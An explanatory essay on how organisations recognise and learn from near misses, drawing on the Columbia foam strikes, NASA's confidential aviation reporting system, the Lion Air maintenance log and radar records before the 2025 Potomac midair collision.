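NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which let hot gas in when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. All seven crew members died. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and that luck had prevented a disaster each time.

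As with the O-rings, the original requirements did not allow for foam coming off the shuttle's external tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. The foam often damaged the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat, and ground crews repaired them before the next flight. People came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem.

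In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank and dented a booster. Managers reviewed the event and allowed flights to continue. During Columbia's final flight, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, looked back at the reasons for that decision, one of which was that no foam strike had yet caused enough damage to endanger a flight. She called the reasoning "lousy" in an email, but her team did not obtain the pictures of the wing that engineers wanted.

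The two cases differ in how much the engineers knew. Engineers had measured the O-ring damage and tested how much material a ring could lose and still seal, but nobody had done comparable work on large pieces of foam. Earlier foam strikes had mostly damaged tiles, so engineers could learn little from them about a strike on the front edge of the wing. Many doubted that something so light could break a wing panel until after the accident, when investigators fired a block of foam at a panel from a shuttle wing and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across.

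### What spacecraft and airline records add

Researchers chose to study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, a study led by Dillon, instead used reports of problems on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. People reported more near misses when NASA had a stronger safety climate, meaning that its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. They also reported more of them on projects with higher stakes, and the two influences interacted.

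Reports might have increased for other reasons, because an important mission may have more staff watching it or more instruments that can go wrong. To check this, the researchers ran laboratory experiments that varied the safety climate and the stakes separately. A stronger safety climate and higher stakes each made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success. According to BYU News, Columbia launched during a period when NASA's staff reported few near misses, so a short list of problems would have been poor evidence that all was well.

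Airlines learn from some near misses but not others. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied whether American airlines became safer after near misses between 1990 and 2007. According to Georgetown University's summary, they improved only when the near miss belonged to a recognised category of event that people knew had caused accidents before. Airlines didn't improve after near misses that carried no clear sign of serious danger.

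Madsen and colleagues illustrate the normalisation of deviance with Southwest Flight 1455, which landed at Burbank, California, in March 2000. The pilots made a steep, fast approach, and the plane ran off the end of the runway, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had landed safely from this type of approach before. The investigators thought that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident, in which case the dangerous approach would have looked like an ordinary landing.

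Near misses are most valuable when they warn of a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet, because airlines can also learn about familiar dangers from past accidents. The airline study points to a gap in learning here, since these near misses have no recognised category. The 1977 event at the Davis-Besse reactor, which preceded Three Mile Island, was a partial exception because several engineers recognised the danger without an earlier accident to guide them.

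### Pressure, weak data and hindsight

The simplest rival explanation is that people recognise the danger but carry on because they are behind schedule. The shuttle programme was under schedule pressure in the 1980s, when NASA had promised far more flights than it could manage, and again by 2003, when it was working towards a fixed date for completing part of the International Space Station. BYU News quotes the Columbia board's conclusion that NASA "had conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety. Safety lost out."

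Vaughan found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, including those for granting waivers, and had believed that the shuttle was safe enough to fly. She had expected to find that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. The experiments partly support her, because participants misread near misses even with no launch date to meet. But the study of unmanned missions shows that what leaders emphasise affects how many near misses people report. Besides tempting people to ignore dangers they have seen, pressure probably leaves them less time and reason to ask whether a success was lucky. Tinsley, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023, similarly blames both poor leadership and more basic psychological factors.

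The second rival explanation is that the engineers had weak data and drew a reasonable conclusion from it. Thiokol's engineers suspected that cold made the O-rings less effective, but they couldn't prove it on the evening before the Challenger launch. Soot had got past the rings on a flight at 53°F, but also on one at 75°F. A pattern was hard to see in the flights with damage alone.

Including the undamaged flights made the pattern clearer. The presidential commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure of the joints was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Their estimate for 31°F is uncertain because every earlier launch was much warmer. Still, the engineers had enough data to justify a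 delay, though not enough to prove that the launch would fail.

The data was weak, and this uncertainty counted in favour of launching because the burden of proof had changed. Before a first flight, engineers would normally have to show that a joint was safe, but after 24 successful flights, the people who wanted to stop had to show that it was unsafe. This change is a large part of what Vaughan means by normalisation, and it matters most when the data is poor.

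Hindsight is a more serious problem for the theory. Investigators know which fault destroyed the shuttle, so they can pick out the earlier signs of it and ask how anyone could have missed them. People at NASA saw these signs among many other problems, most of which never caused an accident. Vaughan herself argues that some of the O-ring evidence was ambiguous or seemed weak at the time, and that some had become so common that it looked routine. Investigators can also suffer from outcome bias, and might have praised the same reviews as thorough if Challenger had returned.

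Some people recognised the danger before the accident, which partly answers this objection. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill people. NASA's restriction on launches dates from the same month. But historians who study only disasters can't tell how often organisations accept a similar fault and no disaster follows. If this is common, the normalisation of deviance may be how nearly all complex machines come to operate, and finding it in a company's records would be a poor way to predict an accident. The NASA and airline studies are more useful because they cover many events that did not end in disaster.

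### Whether experts do better

Experts seem to make the same mistake. NASA employees and contractors rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. According to Dolan's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons from close calls* (2019), pilots are also prone to outcome bias when they judge close calls.

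Trained professionals don't always recognise a near miss. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only 33% correctly recognised a near miss, while 42% called it a hazard. Some of those who called it a hazard may have seen the danger but used a different word, since official definitions disagree. But about half of the nurses said they rarely or never reported near misses to the hospital's system, and they were more inclined to fix the immediate problem than to report it.

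These results don't show what a group of engineers would do. In the experiments, one person usually made a judgement from a short description with little at stake, whereas teams at NASA argued over test results for weeks and had some members who knew the equipment very well. A group might correct an individual's mistake, or its members might reassure each other. Dillon notes that researchers have not yet established which interpretation a group would adopt if some members found a near miss reassuring and others found it alarming.

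Some evidence from real life points the other way. Dillon cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. The unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. In *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, most of those who had had a close call on a farm in the past year rated the risks as high, from 78% for livestock to 91% for general risks to themselves.

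The farm survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could count only close calls that students had recognised and remembered. A student who walked away from a bull and thought no more about it would have reported no close call. The survey may therefore show that people who recognise a near miss take it seriously, which fits the laboratory results. The hurricane study is harder to dismiss, although people who evacuated had already shown they took warnings seriously.

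The evidence for outcome bias in general is now strong, since Aiyer and colleagues found it in a sample more than thirty times the size of the original study's. The evidence that near misses make people take more risks is weaker. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 experiments, and much of the later supporting work comes from the same small group of researchers. Independent replication matters because only about half of the papers in a recent large replication project were successfully replicated, and the typical effect was less than half its original size. An independent team could repeat the rover experiment with working engineers, let them decide in groups, and measure how much a near miss changes their choices.

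## How aviation got people to report their own near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 were approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong winds. They were 44 nautical miles away when the controller cleared them for the approach to runway 12 without giving them a minimum altitude. The captain took the clearance to mean that they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, but the minimum was 3,400 feet until about 18 miles from the airport. The Boeing 727 hit the side of Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 miles out, and all 92 people on board died.

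About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They were also at 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, but they missed the mountain and landed normally. The National Transportation Safety Board learned of this when it investigated the crash. According to its report on the controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974), the crew realised their mistake when they reviewed the approach after landing. *Early Warning*, a paper on confidential reporting, gives a different version, in which the weather was good and the crew could see the mountain.

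Unlike the NASA managers who got used to foam strikes, the United crew recognised that their safe landing had been a near miss, and they reported it. That January, United had set up a programme that let pilots report safety problems to the company anonymously, and it had promised not to punish anyone for what they reported. The airline then asked several of its pilots to read the approach chart. All of them read it correctly, so United decided it didn't need to change its procedures or recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. It did send its own crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before descending, but no system existed for passing such a notice to other airlines.

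Someone from United also told the FAA's control tower at Dulles about the problem, and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the aircraft on radar if they had time. Flight 514 got its clearance at 44 miles and took nearly 20 miles to descend to 1,800 feet. If the clearance had come at 30 miles, the plane would probably have passed well above the mountain.

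The FAA had also received more general warnings. The US Air Force had questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970, TWA itself wrote to the FAA about clearances that didn't include an altitude and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA sent controllers a cautionary notice that December but cancelled it the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion as a contributing cause of the crash.

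TWA and the FAA both knew about the hazard, so the usual account, in which one airline kept a vital warning to itself, is incomplete. But TWA's pilots didn't know that a crew had just come close to hitting a mountain because of it. In *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a later account, the FAA accepts that the accident might not have happened if United's findings had been shared more widely. After the crash, the FAA required controllers to include altitude restrictions in these clearances and ordered airlines to fit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

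### Why the reports go to NASA

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that people had kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment. They recommended a system that gave immunity to pilots and controllers who reported hazards. The FAA launched a reporting programme in spring 1975, but it asked pilots to confess their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

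NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish pilots. In August 1975 the FAA and NASA agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays NASA to run it, but NASA funds the director's post itself to help keep the system independent (NASA, 2017).

Anyone can file a report, including passengers, but most reports come from people who work in aviation. Reporters can describe their own mistake, someone else's, or a hazard that hasn't yet led to an event, such as a confusing chart. Airlines can also send NASA copies of their staff's internal reports. If this had been possible in 1974, United could have passed on its crew's report without first deciding whether it mattered to anyone else.

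### From a report to an alert

The reporter fills in a form online or on paper and describes what happened. One section, the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details.

NASA first checks whether the report describes an accident or a crime. Confidentiality covers neither. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names left on both. It tells people not to use the system to report accidents or crimes.

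Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They decide whether the report needs an urgent alert and whether to analyse it in more detail, and they group reports about the same event. An analyst can telephone the reporter to ask about anything unclear, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start.

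NASA then removes the names and anything else that could identify the people involved. It stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also destroys the original report once the final version is in its database. After that, NASA can't reveal the reporter's name, even if someone demands it. The FAA's official guidance on the system, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The disadvantage is that nobody can ask the reporter new questions if a later accident makes an old report look important.

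If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, usually without waiting for the full analysis. It issues alert bulletins for urgent problems and "for your information" notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. In 2023, for example, NASA alerted the FAA that pilots' and controllers' charts for a navigation beacon gave different directions for the holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA confirmed the error and expected to correct the charts by 5 October. At Dulles, too, pilots and controllers had understood the same procedure differently.

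Most reports don't lead to an alert. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976. NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although in February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of that month's reports, private and other general aviation pilots 16%, and flight attendants 15%. Even when NASA doesn't issue an alert, it may publish the report in a searchable database or print extracts in a monthly newsletter, so a crew can learn from a near miss at another airline.

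### What the reporter gets in return

Someone who files a report gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA can't use the report, or anything it learns from it, to penalise anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. Second, if the FAA finds out about the same mistake another way, perhaps because a controller saw it on radar, it may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they meet the agency's conditions.

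The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it. The stamped strip serves as proof.

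This gives pilots a selfish reason to report. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed can file a report as insurance against a penalty. But the FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, which normally rules out a second waiver for five years. The protection is therefore of little use to pilots who are repeatedly caught breaking the rules.

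### Which acts a just culture protects

Safety specialists call this approach a just culture. People can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but remain answerable for reckless or deliberate acts. GAJSC (2025), a newsletter on the safety of private flying, quotes a former head of American air traffic services who saw the benefits of encouraging staff to admit unintentional errors. The European Union applies a similar principle in its aviation law, Regulation 376/2014, which protects actions that are reasonable for someone with the same training and experience, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

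Cases are harder to judge when someone made a deliberate choice but didn't intend the result. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming wanted the FAA to waive his penalty. The federal appeals court compared two people who spill coffee. One turns suddenly and knocks over the cup, while the other has chosen to leave it on the edge of a table. Neither meant to spill the coffee, but only the first acted inadvertently. By the same reasoning, misreading an altimeter is inadvertent, but choosing not to look at it isn't. The court upheld the captain's suspension.

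By that test, the United captain would probably have qualified for protection, because he had looked at the chart and overlooked the minimum altitude. The captain of Flight 514 made much the same mistake, but he would not have been protected had he survived, because his flight ended in an accident. Treating the two crews differently for nearly the same decision looks like outcome bias, but the rule has a practical reason. Investigators examine an airline accident whether or not anyone volunteers a report, whereas they may never hear of a near miss unless the crew report it.

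Who decides how a report is treated depends on the programme. NASA decides only whether a report describes an accident or a crime. The FAA decides whether a violation was inadvertent, and a pilot who disagrees can appeal to the NTSB and then to the courts. Many American airlines also run their own programmes, in which a committee of airline, pilots' union and FAA representatives decides whether to accept a report. Wei and Heim counted at least eight voluntary programmes run by the FAA for different groups of workers.

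These arrangements matter because people must decide whether to report before they know how anyone will classify their mistake. A pilot may trust a committee that includes a colleague more than a regulator acting alone. If people cannot predict the decision, even a lenient rule may not persuade them to report.

### Does protection weaken accountability?

One objection to waiving penalties for pilots who disclose their own near misses is that a pilot can endanger a hundred passengers and avoid a suspension by filing a report. The passengers may never find out. Penalties also encourage people to be careful, so a pilot who expects a waiver might check the chart less thoroughly.

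Defenders of the system can reply that it gives up little deterrence. Penalties can discourage pilots from choosing to break rules, and deliberate violations still get no waiver. Penalties are much less likely to prevent mistakes that pilots don't know they are making. The danger of crashing also gives pilots a stronger reason to be careful than the risk of a suspension.

The FAA also gives up less information than it might seem. It can still investigate anything it learns from radar, inspections or complaints. It can't act on what appears only in a NASA report, but without the promise of protection, the pilot might not have written that report. The FAA's main loss is the penalties it waives in cases it would have discovered anyway. In return, it hears about many events it would otherwise have missed. Nobody can say exactly how many, because we don't know who would have reported without protection,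 but the witnesses at the hearing on Flight 514 said clearly that fear had kept people quiet.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A regulator that wants to learn should make reporting safe, while one that wants to hold people responsible needs names and the power to act. They suggest policymakers who want both may need separate systems. American aviation has roughly this arrangement, in which NASA collects confidential reports and the FAA enforces the rules.

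The reply is weaker when a company is at fault. If an airline pressures tired crews to fly, removing identifying details protects the airline as well as the pilot who reports it. NASA's alerts may prompt someone to look into the problem, but the public can't identify the airline from the database. NASA says the system isn't meant for whistleblowing or enforcement, so people who want to expose an employer need another channel with its own legal protection.

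### The Lion Air log entry

A report can also fail because of what it leaves out. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a sensor that engineers had fitted that day. Its readings of the angle at which air met the aircraft were about 21 degrees too high, so the aircraft's computers responded as if it were about to stall. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight as a warning, and after the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic system MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using to move the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and continued to Jakarta.

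After landing, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He didn't mention that the control column had shaken or that the crew had had to switch off the motor. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed, found that the systems passed their tests and released the aircraft for service. The next morning it took off with a different crew and the same faulty sensor, and MCAS began to push the nose down again. This crew didn't switch off the motor. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

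Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that the details missing from the log entry had made it harder for the engineers and the next crew to respond correctly. They also found serious faults in the design of MCAS and in the work on the sensor, so the log entry was only one of several causes. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the captain on 28 October couldn't have named it, but he could have described what the aircraft did and how the crew regained control.

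ASRS would have been too slow to help, because its analysts have up to five working days to read a report and the aircraft was flying again the next morning. The maintenance log was the right place for the warning, but the captain had to decide which symptoms mattered. A form with questions about whether the stall warning had sounded and whether the crew had switched anything off might have brought out the missing details. An engineer could also have asked the captain those questions before releasing the aircraft.

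### Why more reports don't mean more danger

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023. More people now know about the system, filing online is easier, and airlines send NASA reports from their own programmes, so the increase doesn't show that flying became more dangerous. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. NASA received 107,879 in 2019 but 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

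To work out how often something goes wrong, analysts need to know how many times it happened and how many flights there were. Voluntary reports provide neither figure. They also don't reliably show which group of workers sees the most near misses. Controllers, for example, sent only 3% of the reports in February 2026, but they have a separate FAA programme, and the waiver for people who report to NASA doesn't cover them. Automatic flight data and surveys of pilots are better sources for estimating rates.

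Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) may be wrong. NASA warns users of *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the reports. A pilot may misremember an altitude or leave out something embarrassing, and analysts choose which reports to enter in the public database. The reports are still useful for discovering problems. A single account of a misleading chart can be enough, because someone can check the chart.

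NASA also can't make anyone fix the problem. It can only pass on the warning and ask what came of it. In the system's first quarter of operation, in 1976, NASA sent out 130 alert bulletins and received 108 responses, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. Action was under way on 70 of the bulletins, just over half. Some of the others may have concerned problems that turned out to be minor or had already been fixed, so the figure doesn't show that the FAA ignored the rest.

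Sending United's near miss to the FAA through ASRS might not have prevented the Flight 514 crash, because the FAA had already had TWA's warning for four years without resolving the problem. But other airlines can also learn from ASRS reports without waiting for the regulator. With such a report, TWA could have told its own pilots about the near miss at Dulles, as United did.

NASA says reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) contributed to several changes in how crews work, including a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. NASA also admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The case for ASRS therefore rests mainly on the hazards that people have corrected after an alert, and less on the long decline in airline accidents, which has many other causes.

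### What happens when reporters hear nothing back

The FAA's *NASA Reporting* notes that medical care providers have adopted the ASRS model, but hospitals have found it harder to get people to report. In *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting*, Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed doctors and nurses at hospitals in South Australia. Nearly all of them knew their hospital had a reporting system, but more than a third of the doctors had never used it. The most common barrier for both groups was a lack of feedback, cited by 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses. Staff were more likely to report events with immediate, visible results, such as falls, than near misses.

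A pilot who reports to NASA gets the stamped strip back and may later see the lesson in the newsletter. A nurse who reports a mix-up between two drugs may never hear whether anyone read the report. If the same mix-up happens again, she has little reason to spend time on another form.

Legal protection is also weaker in American hospitals. A 2005 federal law restricts the use of certain safety reports in court, but it doesn't offer staff a waiver like the FAA's. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients in a sample of people covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

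Fear can't explain all of that figure, because in most of these cases staff didn't think they had to report the event. Many saw the harm as an expected complication of treatment. Better legal protection wouldn't have helped with those events. Hospitals would first have needed to tell staff more clearly what to report, with examples from their own wards.

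## Near misses recorded in data that nobody had examined

A reporting system depends on people noticing a near miss and deciding to report it. Radar and flight recorders record near misses even when nobody notices them, but someone still has to examine the data to find them.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. That March, the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* identified 15,214 earlier cases, between October 2021 and December 2024, in which an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than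 200 feet apart vertically.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report, added a third measure:

| Horizontal distance under | Vertical distance under | Events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile | 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 |
| 600 feet | 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 |
| 1,500 feet | 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 |

Most of the 15,214 events probably weren't near misses. When helicopter pilots said they could see an airliner, controllers often let them keep clear of it by eye (visual separation), and the counts don't show which events involved this. The 85 closest events are harder to dismiss, although they amount to about one in 11,000 of the airport's 944,179 airline arrivals and departures. All 85 involved an arriving airliner.

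A rough calculation gives an idea of the danger. The jet was about 76 feet wide and 25 feet tall, and the helicopter about 54 feet wide and 17 feet tall. If we treat them as solid boxes, they touch when their centres pass within 65 feet horizontally and 21 feet vertically. Suppose the aircraft in the 85 closest events had passed each other at random distances within the limits of 1,500 and 200 feet. The chance of a collision each time would have been:

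(65 ÷ 1,500) × (21 ÷ 200) = 0.0046

Over 85 events, that works out to about one collision every eight years. The real risk was lower because pilots steer away from aircraft they can see. But even if they avoided nine out of ten of these collisions, there would still be one about every 80 years at this airport alone.

The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33, and closer if it drifted towards the airport. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Radar data for the 13 months up to the accident covered 523 helicopter flights along that part of the route, and 260 of them went above the ceiling at some point.

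### Who held the records

The FAA had most of the data. Its air traffic organisation used a system called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), which automatically flags potentially dangerous encounters. ARIA generated 874 preliminary reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none of them as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period.

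Part of the reason was the way staff reviewed the reports. Homendy (2026), the chair of the NTSB, told the Senate in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that reviewers concentrated on whether people had followed the rules. They made their own judgements about the chance of a collision and didn't normally look for voluntary reports of the same event. This approach was badly suited to visual separation, because a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without anyone breaking a rule.

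A second FAA radar system held records of 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025, counting only helicopters on Route 4 and the neighbouring Route 1. The FAA did not use this system to track close encounters or helicopters flying above their altitude limit until after the accident.

PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, couldn't see data from either system. It did have records from its own aircraft, including alerts from the collision avoidance system that airliners carry. This system instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. But it doesn't give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, where they would often be false alarms, so it couldn't give one to the jet's crew just before the collision with the helicopter.

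These alerts made Reagan National look safer than average. Between February 2020 and February 2025, pilots near the airport received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. An analyst using these alerts to choose which airports to investigate would probably have started elsewhere. The system gives a weaker warning, "Traffic, traffic", at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport weren't set up to save those warnings for later analysis.

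The Army knew the least about near misses. It had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data for safety, although Defense Department policy required one. An Army official said the department had turned down requests to fund it. The Army used recorded data from its Black Hawks only for maintenance. Its database of near misses contained 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none near the airport.

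Helicopter crews often didn't know they had been involved in a near miss. If a helicopter without a collision avoidance system sets off an alert in an airliner, only the airliner's crew hear it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered alerts, which suggests that others might have done the same if someone had told them.

### How flight data monitoring works

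Many airlines routinely check recordings from ordinary flights as well as from those that go wrong. An aircraft's recorder stores measurements, known as parameters, such as speed, height, engine power and the position of the controls. The recorder on the jet that crashed tracked about 400 parameters, and the helicopter's tracked about 70.

The airline copies the data after a flight, and software compares it with preset thresholds. The software might flag an aircraft that descends too fast just before landing. Analysts then check whether the event was real or a sensor was faulty. They also look for patterns, such as one airport where crews often approach too fast. Because the airline knows how many flights it made, it can calculate a rate. PSA expresses its safety data as events per 10,000 flights.

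Pilots would have good reason to oppose this monitoring if their managers or the FAA could use every recording against them. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA agreed not to use data from approved programmes to penalise airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines also agree with pilots' unions to limit who can find out which crew was flying. Often only one trusted person, usually a pilot, can identify the crew and ask them what happened.

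Airlines can learn more by pooling their data, since a problem that one airline sees twice a year may affect twenty others. In the United States they do this through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit company, removes identifying details from the data, combines it with sources such as radar and weather records, and gives members the results. ASIAS had more than 250 members in 2024, including 45 airlines but not the US Army.

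ASIAS had found some risk of collisions with helicopters near two groups of bridges, one upriver and one downriver of the airport. It couldn't detect the risk closer to the runways because it relied on alerts that the aircraft didn't give at low heights. ASIAS also analyses trends rather than individual events, and PSA said that PSA's data took three to six months to appear in ASIAS. Events that nobody recognises on the day therefore remain undiscovered for at least that long.

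The promise of confidentiality encourages airlines to share their data, but it also keeps the data from outsiders who might recognise the danger. Radar data is easier to share because the FAA collects it without relying on the airlines' cooperation.

### What recordings miss

Airline pilots filed 85 voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters near Reagan National between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year. (This count is separate from the 85 closest radar events; the matching numbers are a coincidence.) Radar recorded about 65 encounters a year in which the aircraft were within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Even if each report had described a different one of these encounters, the reports would have covered less than a third of them. Other reporting systems held some more reports, but pilots could not report encounters in which they never saw the other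 aircraft.

Recordings can show that two aircraft came close, but not why. In reports to NASA's confidential system, controllers described how hard it was to handle helicopters and airliners at the same time. One pilot, who had changed course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter, thought the cause might have been confusion about where aircraft landing on runway 33 should be. Another pilot reported that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the airliner and then seemed to turn directly into its path.

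According to that last report, an Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a controller's warning about another aircraft before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away. Radar data would not reveal this weakness, because it would show the two aircraft passing safely, as if visual separation had worked. On the night of the collision, the helicopter's crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight, but the NTSB found no sign that they knew they were about to hit it.

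An analyst would therefore have needed both the radar data, which showed how often aircraft came close, and the reports, which gave a reason to doubt that pilots could always see each other.

### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA had also tried to find out how often things went wrong by surveying pilots chosen at random, in a project called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Interviewers telephoned roughly 24,000 airline and private pilots between 2001 and 2004. They asked how many times events such as a near collision or a bird strike had happened to the pilot in a recent period, usually the previous 60 days, and how much the pilot had flown, so that NASA could work out a rate.

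The survey avoided the main weakness of voluntary reports because the researchers chose whom to ask, and about four in five of the pilots they contacted took part. They repeated the questions month after month, so they could also see whether an event was becoming more common.

NASA didn't publish the results. When the Associated Press requested them under freedom of information law, NASA refused because releasing them could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt their business. In October 2007 the Associated Press reported the refusal and, citing a person familiar with the survey, said that pilots had described at least twice as many near midair collisions and bird strikes as other government systems had recorded. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, then told Congress that the agency shouldn't have given commercial harm as a reason. NASA released an edited version of the data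 on 31 December.

Griffin also said that NASA hadn't validated the results, and some of the doubts about them were serious. Pilots may misremember when something happened or round their answers. A captain and first officer can both report the same event, as can the crew of the other aircraft in a near collision, so analysts who add up the answers will count some events several times. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford survey expert who had helped design the project, defended its methods.

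In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the survey and thought that its design was generally sound but that problems with the sample, among others, made the results hard to analyse. A National Research Council committee that reviewed it the same year was more critical and advised against using the published data to estimate rates or trends. NASA had removed details to protect the pilots' identities, which limited what outsiders could check.

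The higher numbers could mean that other systems were missing events, that pilots were overcounting them, or both. The survey could still have been useful for spotting changes. If pilots overcounted near collisions by about the same proportion every year, a sharp rise would still have been a warning. It would have been better to publish the data with a clear account of its problems than to withhold it because it was uncertain.

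### What it takes for stored data to give a warning

Reagan National had years of records, and several organisations had access to some of them. Records like these can prevent an accident only if someone defines what to search for, makes a person or team responsible for searching, decides which results need attention, and requires someone to respond.

The FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close, so it couldn't easily compare airports or track one over time. The NTSB recommended that it adopt an objective definition and publish a database of the encounters that meet it. After the accident, the FAA used measures of distance to look for conflicts between helicopters and airliners at other airports. But in February 2026, Homendy told senators that the agency still hadn't produced the simple definition of a close call that the NTSB wanted, according to FedScoop's *FAA,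 DOD data silos were partly to blame*.

Several organisations could have counted these encounters, but none treated it as their job. FAA managers were supposed to review helicopter route charts every year, but the agency couldn't produce any record that they had done so for Washington. The safety officer in the Army battalion that flew the helicopter spent about three-quarters of his time on ground safety and occupational health. The NTSB recommended that the Army start monitoring its helicopters' flight data and set up a flight safety office separate from its work on occupational health.

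The owner also has to tell the people involved before the evidence becomes hard to use. Analysts later examined 366 collision avoidance alerts near the airport over two years and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to notify both sides promptly after such an event.

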